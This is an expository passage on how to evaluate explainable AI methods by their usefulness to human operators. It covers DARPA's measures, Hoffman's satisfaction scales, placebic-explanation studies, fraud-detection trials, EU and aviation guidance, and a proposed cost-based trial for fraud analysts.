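A nearest-neighbour explanation supports an AI's label for a photograph, such as the species of a bird, by showing the most similar labelled photographs the AI has. If the bird in the new photograph has a different beak, the viewer has a reason to reject the label. Fok and Weld cite a study of image classification in which people given such examples outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also outperformed both, so the examples may have contributed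 little.

Explanations have more clearly helped developers find faults. LIME showed that one classifier relied on snow to label images as wolves, and another relied on message headers to label text as being about atheism. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that used intensive care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. Inspecting the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death, so its predictions might be bad if the pattern of religious visits changed.

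An explanation showing that a model relied on a priest's visit to predict a patient's death would be much less useful to the patient's doctor than to the model's developer. The visit may be a sign that staff expect the patient to die, so the explanation doesn't show the doctor that this prediction is wrong. The developer has to decide whether the model should use that variable at all, and the explanation nearly answers that question. The developer can also test the answer on thousands of records, and a single correction would apply to every later prediction.

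In the maze, Wikipedia and fault-finding tasks, people could check the explanation against something they already knew or could look up, and this took less work than solving the problem from scratch. Operators can't check most explanations of medical and legal predictions this way, because they would need to know the outcome already.

### A trial that would separate the accounts

Fok and Weld suggest a variation on the maze that could test their theory, in which the maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest. Drawing only the route to that exit doesn't prove the answer, because another exit might be closer. Drawing the shortest route to each exit lets a person compare all three. Fok and Weld predict that only the drawing with all three routes will produce complementary performance.

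A similar trial could use operators' real work, since results from proxy tasks may not carry over. Suppose pharmacists use 100 patient records to choose which of three drugs is safe for each patient, knowing that exactly one is. An AI recommends the right drug in 80 cases. One group sees only its answer and confidence. Another also sees scores for the parts of the record that influenced the AI most. A third sees the two entries that, according to the AI, rule out the other drugs. When the AI is wrong, at least one of those entries won't justify excluding a drug. It might record an allergy of the patient's mother, and a pharmacist who notices this can work out which drug is safe.

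Before deciding, half of the pharmacists in each group would have to answer a short question about what the AI had shown them. The accounts predict different results relative to showing only the answer and confidence.

| Reason for weak results | Influence scores | Quoted entries |
|---|---|---|
| People don't engage | More errors corrected, but only with the question | More errors corrected, but only with the question |
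| Explanations persuade | Fewer errors corrected, fewer correct answers overridden | Fewer errors corrected, fewer correct answers overridden |
| People can't check the answer | Little change, even with the question | More errors corrected, even without the question |

The results might combine two rows. If influence scores reduced corrections and quoted entries increased them, explanations would persuade people mainly when there was nothing to check. To test whether the form of an explanation is persuasive on its own, another group could see placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information.

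The trial could also include the experiment that Berger and colleagues found missing. Half of the pharmacists in each group would learn the right answer after each of the first 50 cases, and nobody would get feedback on the last 50. If feedback made the influence scores useful in those later cases, the pharmacists would have learned which patterns of scores tend to accompany errors, even though they couldn't check any single answer. The researchers should also record how long each decision takes, because a hospital gains little from quoted entries if checking them takes as long as reading the whole record.

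## Whether explanation quality can be measured against operators' needs

A trial like the one with pharmacists could take months, and a developer choosing among twenty versions of an explanation can't run twenty trials. Most researchers therefore use quicker tests, such as counting the rules in an explanation or asking people whether they like it. These tests are worth using only if explanations that score well on them also help operators at work.

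### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests by how closely they resemble the real job. The examples in the table use the imaginary fraud detector.

| Level | Participants and task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real operators doing their real job | Fraud analysts review payments with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Other people doing a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the detector's score |
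| Functionally grounded | No people | Software counts the inputs that an explanation mentions |

In a simplified task, people might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what change would produce a different output. These tasks don't depend on whether the output is correct, so researchers can test the explanation separately from the model. For real jobs, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the AI's explanations with ones written by people. This is a demanding standard, since an AI's explanation may be better than none and still much worse than a note from a senior colleague.

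Some researchers consider tests without people most appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that the measured property matters to readers. That condition is hard to meet. In the alien experiments, new concepts slowed readers far more than extra lines did, so counting lines could easily favour the explanation that slows readers more.

To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for each real job, a column for each explanation method, and the measured performance in each cell. Software could use patterns in the filled cells to predict which method would suit a new job. But filling each cell by measurement requires an experiment with people who do that job, and a table of 50 jobs and 20 methods has 1,000 cells.

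### DARPA's measures and Hoffman's scales

DARPA gave its teams a framework with five kinds of measure, which Gunning and Aha set out:

- Satisfaction: users rate how clear and useful the explanation is.
- Mental model: users show how well they understand single decisions and the whole system, for example by predicting what it will do next.
- Task performance: researchers check whether users' decisions improve.
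- Trust: researchers check whether users rely on the system when they should.
- Correctability: users find and correct the system's errors. DARPA treated this as extra credit.

The plan called for four experimental conditions, in which people would use the system with full explanations, with partial explanations, or with none, or use a state-of-the-art system that couldn't produce explanations. Removing the explanations shows what they add, and removing part of them shows whether that part matters. Comparing the system with the unexplainable one shows whether developers gave up performance to make theirs explainable. The plan included no group that would receive placebic explanations, which carry no useful information, so the design couldn't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of getting one at all.

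Robert Hoffman's team, which supplied the psychology behind the framework, proposed that a good and satisfying explanation improves the user's mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers two questionnaires for assessing whether an explanation is good and satisfying. The first is a checklist that researchers who didn't build the system use to judge qualities such as clarity and precision. The second is a satisfaction scale on which people who have used the system rate, for example, whether the explanation is complete, has enough detail and is useful for their goals.

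To test the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting, mostly computer scientists and other researchers, which statements belonged on it. Eight students and junior researchers then used it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of subjects such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75, compared with 30.00 for the bad ones, a large difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and partly false. The scale can therefore probably detect a very poor explanation, but this study doesn't show that it can detect a well-written one that tells people nothing.

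### What DARPA's teams had found by 2021

The teams' experiments involved about 12,700 people, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who managed the programme in its later years. About 10,800 took part without supervision, for example online. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Turek adds that measurements can change over time, so one session may not predict what an operator gains after a month.

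The slides give no effect sizes for these conclusions, and the results are hard to combine because the teams worked on different problems. The finding about wrong answers also conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' experiments, in which explanations made people less accurate on two of three tasks when the AI's answer was wrong.

One medical study shows why DARPA needed several measures. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example scans to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. By DARPA's measures, this is good evidence that the radiologists had an accurate mental model of the algorithm, but not that their diagnoses improved.

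Even two measures of the same mental model can disagree. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by DARPA's team at Oregon State University. In it, 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game and tried to predict each of 14 decisions. One group saw heatmaps of what the AI was attending to, another saw bars showing the rewards it expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Afterward, everyone wrote down how they thought the AI worked. Only the people who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had seen none. But the descriptions alone would not have shown that predictions in every group varied greatly from one decision to the next, or that no group clearly improved with practice.

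The Oregon State team later gave people a procedure for using the explanations, adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews. Participants predicted what the AI would do, watched what it did, explained why, and recorded what they had learned. In a test with experienced strategy game players, those who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems in the AI's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for those who had the same explanations but no procedure. The first group also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct, so they weren't just guessing more often. A test may therefore underrate an explanation if it omits the procedure operators would use with it.

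### Testing without a correct answer

Researchers could easily measure faithfulness if they had a correct explanation to compare with, but for a large trained model they usually don't. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, describe several substitutes. Researchers can explain a model that is already transparent, as LIME's developers did, but a method that works there may fail on a more complicated model. They can compare an explanation with the parts of an image that people marked as important, but this rewards plausibility. For the classifier that relied on snow, a map that highlighted the wolf would score better than an accurate map that highlighted the snow. Researchers can also generate artificial data from a known rule, but a model trained on it may learn a different rule that fits equally well. Randomisation tests,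 which check whether an explanation depends on the model at all, also have faults.

Researchers who study the insides of models can instead change a component and measure what happens. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions that uses this idea.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of changing the components? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
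| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which changing them has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random seed or a rephrased prompt? | Similarity of the features found in separate runs |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance after disabling them, or everything else |
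| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in predicting the model's behaviour |

Suppose a circuit is meant to explain how a model closes brackets. The model scores 0.90 on this task, 0.36 when researchers disable the circuit, and 0.72 when they disable everything except the circuit. Then

necessity = 1 − 0.36/0.90 = 0.60,

sufficiency = 0.72/0.90 = 0.80.

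Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both tests on randomly chosen sets with the same number of components, because disabling almost anything may do some damage. The results also depend on how researchers score the task. If they measure accuracy on yes-or-no questions, guessing scores 0.50, so destroying the behaviour completely would give a necessity of only 0.44.

Four of the five dimensions need no operators. Human interpretability does require people, and its main measure is

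P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

This resembles DARPA's test of the mental model. Another measure is how many more of the model's errors people can fix with the explanation. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are slow and expensive, and that an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a domain expert. They want researchers to report all five dimensions, not just the favourable ones, which would help expose explanations that are persuasive but unfaithful. But the framework doesn't specify how to weigh the dimensions against each other, and a circuit could do very well on the first four while giving a fraud analyst nothing to act on.

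### Explanations that satisfy without informing

The idea of placebic explanations comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the favour was small, an empty reason, such as needing to make copies, worked about as well as a real one. Empty explanations could likewise raise people's satisfaction ratings of AI systems.

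Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared useful and placebic explanations by teaching people two chess tactics. An AI recommended moves during practice puzzles. One group also got useful explanations, such as that a move "forks the king and rook with your pawn". Another got placebic explanations, which repeated what they already knew, such as that the move was the most advantageous. A third group got no explanations. Participants then tried up to five puzzles without help and were scored on speed and on how few moves they needed.

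Average test scores were 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. Only the difference between useful and placebic explanations was significant. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly among the three groups. The researchers discarded 44% of the test attempts because people hadn't finished, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes. That left only 70 people, so the result needed support from a larger study.

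The same researchers provided one in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They asked 189 people to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each practice case, everyone saw the best answer. A useful explanation added, for example, that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A placebic one added only that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. Nobody received explanations in the test that followed.

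| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People who received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who received placebic ones, and earned significantly larger bonuses than either of the other groups. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a company that relied on this rating would have had no reason to choose the useful explanations.

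Other ratings were more informative. People who felt the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who found the explanations helpful (−0.32). Satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to errors. Shymanski and colleagues think people were mostly judging their own performance. The data couldn't show whether useful explanations seemed more helpful than placebic ones.

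Both experiments tested how well people learned a subject from explanations that researchers had written by hand. Most operators use the AI while they work, so the performance gains may not carry over to them. Evidence from intensive care doctors supports the warning about ratings, since their reports of how useful explanations were didn't predict whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

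### Simplified tasks and real work

Measuring performance doesn't solve the problem if the test task differs too much from the real job. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two projects by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their partners. In one, fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases with known outcomes, using data from the company Feedzai. The researchers tested LIME, SHAP and a method for explaining decision trees against a display that showed only the model's score. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

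*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, 2022) reports that this fraud study led to "drastically different conclusions" from earlier work, and warns that seemingly trivial design choices can mislead. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an experiment that also used real fraud analysts and a working detector, on payments the detector was uncertain about. Even with real users and data, such a study could favour the wrong explanation if it counted a missed £10 fraud the same as a missed £1,000 fraud.

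The other project concerned academic conferences, whose organisers must match each submitted paper with a suitable reviewer. Because organisers are busy, the researchers gave other people a simpler task, matching a summary to the right article. Some participants saw passages highlighted by standard explanation methods. Most of them found the highlights helpful, and they were more confident, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's prediction. In one example, the methods failed to highlight a mention of rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

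A method designed for the task did better than both the standard explanations and the prediction alone. It highlighted passages that resembled the summary, without explaining the model. This supports the view that operators often need help with the decision more than they need an explanation of the AI. But the task was a stand-in for the real one, so the experiment can't show that conference organisers would benefit, or that standard highlights would harm their decisions.

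Chen and Talwalkar also describe a cheaper way to screen explanations. Researchers train a model to make the operator's decision using exactly what the operator would see, such as the payment, the detector's score and the explanation. If adding the explanation doesn't make the model more accurate, the explanation may contain little information that helps with the decision. At Feedzai, the simulation matched the disappointing results from real analysts. It can still be wrong, because an explanation that doesn't help the model might draw a tired analyst's attention to the right line, and the model might use patterns that no analyst would notice. Chen and Talwalkar therefore recommend using simulations to decide which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

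### Scarce experts and different needs

Realistic studies are rare partly because experts have other work. The analysts at Feedzai periodically took time from their normal duties to participate. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people. They read those 253 and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included some kind of human study, or 0.7% of the original total.

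That figure is best read as a minimum, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and required a word such as "human" or "user" right before a word such as "experiment", "test", "feedback" or "interview". It would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study" or "35 neurosurgeons". The total also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test with operators may be unnecessary. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten papers with human evaluations, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five included an evaluation with users. The true share for papers that propose new methods may be closer to one in five.

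The quality of the 128 studies is also a concern. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to test systems meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists. Many asked little more than whether people found the system explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously bad ones.

Even a study with the right experts measures only some of their needs. Operators, developers and regulators need different things, and one person's needs also change. Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that lead people to look for an explanation. Of these, a drone operator might ask before a mission how to use the system, during it what the system will do next, and afterwards how to avoid its failures. A detailed account of the drone's planning could be excellent in the later review and dangerous to read in flight, so a single quality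 score would be meaningless.

Sokol and Vogt think a main reason studies of explanations contradict one another is that researchers neglect such differences. They propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately. For example, researchers could check computationally whether a counterfactual is correct, and run experiments with people to learn how best to present it. They could then reuse tested parts and run fewer large trials. Sokol and Vogt acknowledge that the whole system would still need testing. People can misread a perfectly faithful explanation, as most participants did in the experiments on what readers infer.

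### What law and aviation guidance require

European law requires explanations to meet operators' needs but sets no measure of whether they do. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The Act doesn't specify how often they must interpret the output correctly, how quickly, or how to test this.

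The Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection from that category, so a loan officer may benefit from these duties when a fraud analyst doesn't. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

Aviation guidance describes the operator in more detail. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, separates what pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations from what developers and accident investigators need. It expects applicants for approval to fit the detail and timing of explanations to the task, the situation and the user's expertise. These are the right things to consider, but applicants still have to work out what counts as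 suitable. The paper is guidance, not law, and in November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

### A test for a fraud analyst

A company could measure whether an explanation meets the needs of an operator in one role, doing one task. For example, a fraud analyst at an online retailer might approve or decline payments that a detector can't classify confidently. The explanation names the three inputs that raised the payment's score most. Developers would first change those inputs and check that the score moves as the explanation implies. Explanations that fail this check shouldn't be tested with analysts.

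The trial would use past payments, the analysts' normal screen and their normal time limits. The payments should come from a random sample that the retailer had approved whatever their score, because nobody learns whether a declined payment was honest. Twenty analysts would each work for a few days in each of five conditions, in varying order and with different payments:

- the payment details alone
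- the details and the detector's score
- the details, the score and a placebic explanation, such as "this payment matches patterns associated with risk"
- the details, the score and the real explanation
- the details, the score and a summary of the customer's usual purchases, which doesn't explain the detector

The main outcome would be the total cost of the decisions. Approving a fraudulent £400 order loses £400, while declining an honest one might lose £40 in profit. Suppose that, over 100 payments, explanations help an analyst catch one more £400 fraud but lead to five more honest orders being declined. They also add a minute to each review, at 50p a minute. The retailer saves £400 but loses £200 in profit and spends £50 on the analyst's time, so it gains £150 overall, even though the analyst makes four fewer correct decisions.

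The trial would need about 2,600 decisions in each condition, or 130 per analyst, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83%. This estimate assumes the decisions are independent. Costs vary more than accuracy because a few large frauds can dominate the total, so the retailer would probably need more cases to detect anything but a large saving.

The analysts would also rate their satisfaction, so the retailer could check whether the ratings predicted the savings. Afterwards, they would predict the detector's scores for new payments without seeing explanations, to test whether their mental models had improved. The retailer could repeat a smaller version of the trial a few months later and whenever developers retrained the detector.

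The real explanation would have to save more than both the score alone and the placebic text. If it beat only the score, the benefit would not have come from its content. Perhaps any extra text makes analysts slow down, and the retailer could slow them down more cheaply. If the summary of past purchases saved the most, the retailer should show analysts the summary instead and keep the explanation for developers who have to find out why the detector makes mistakes.
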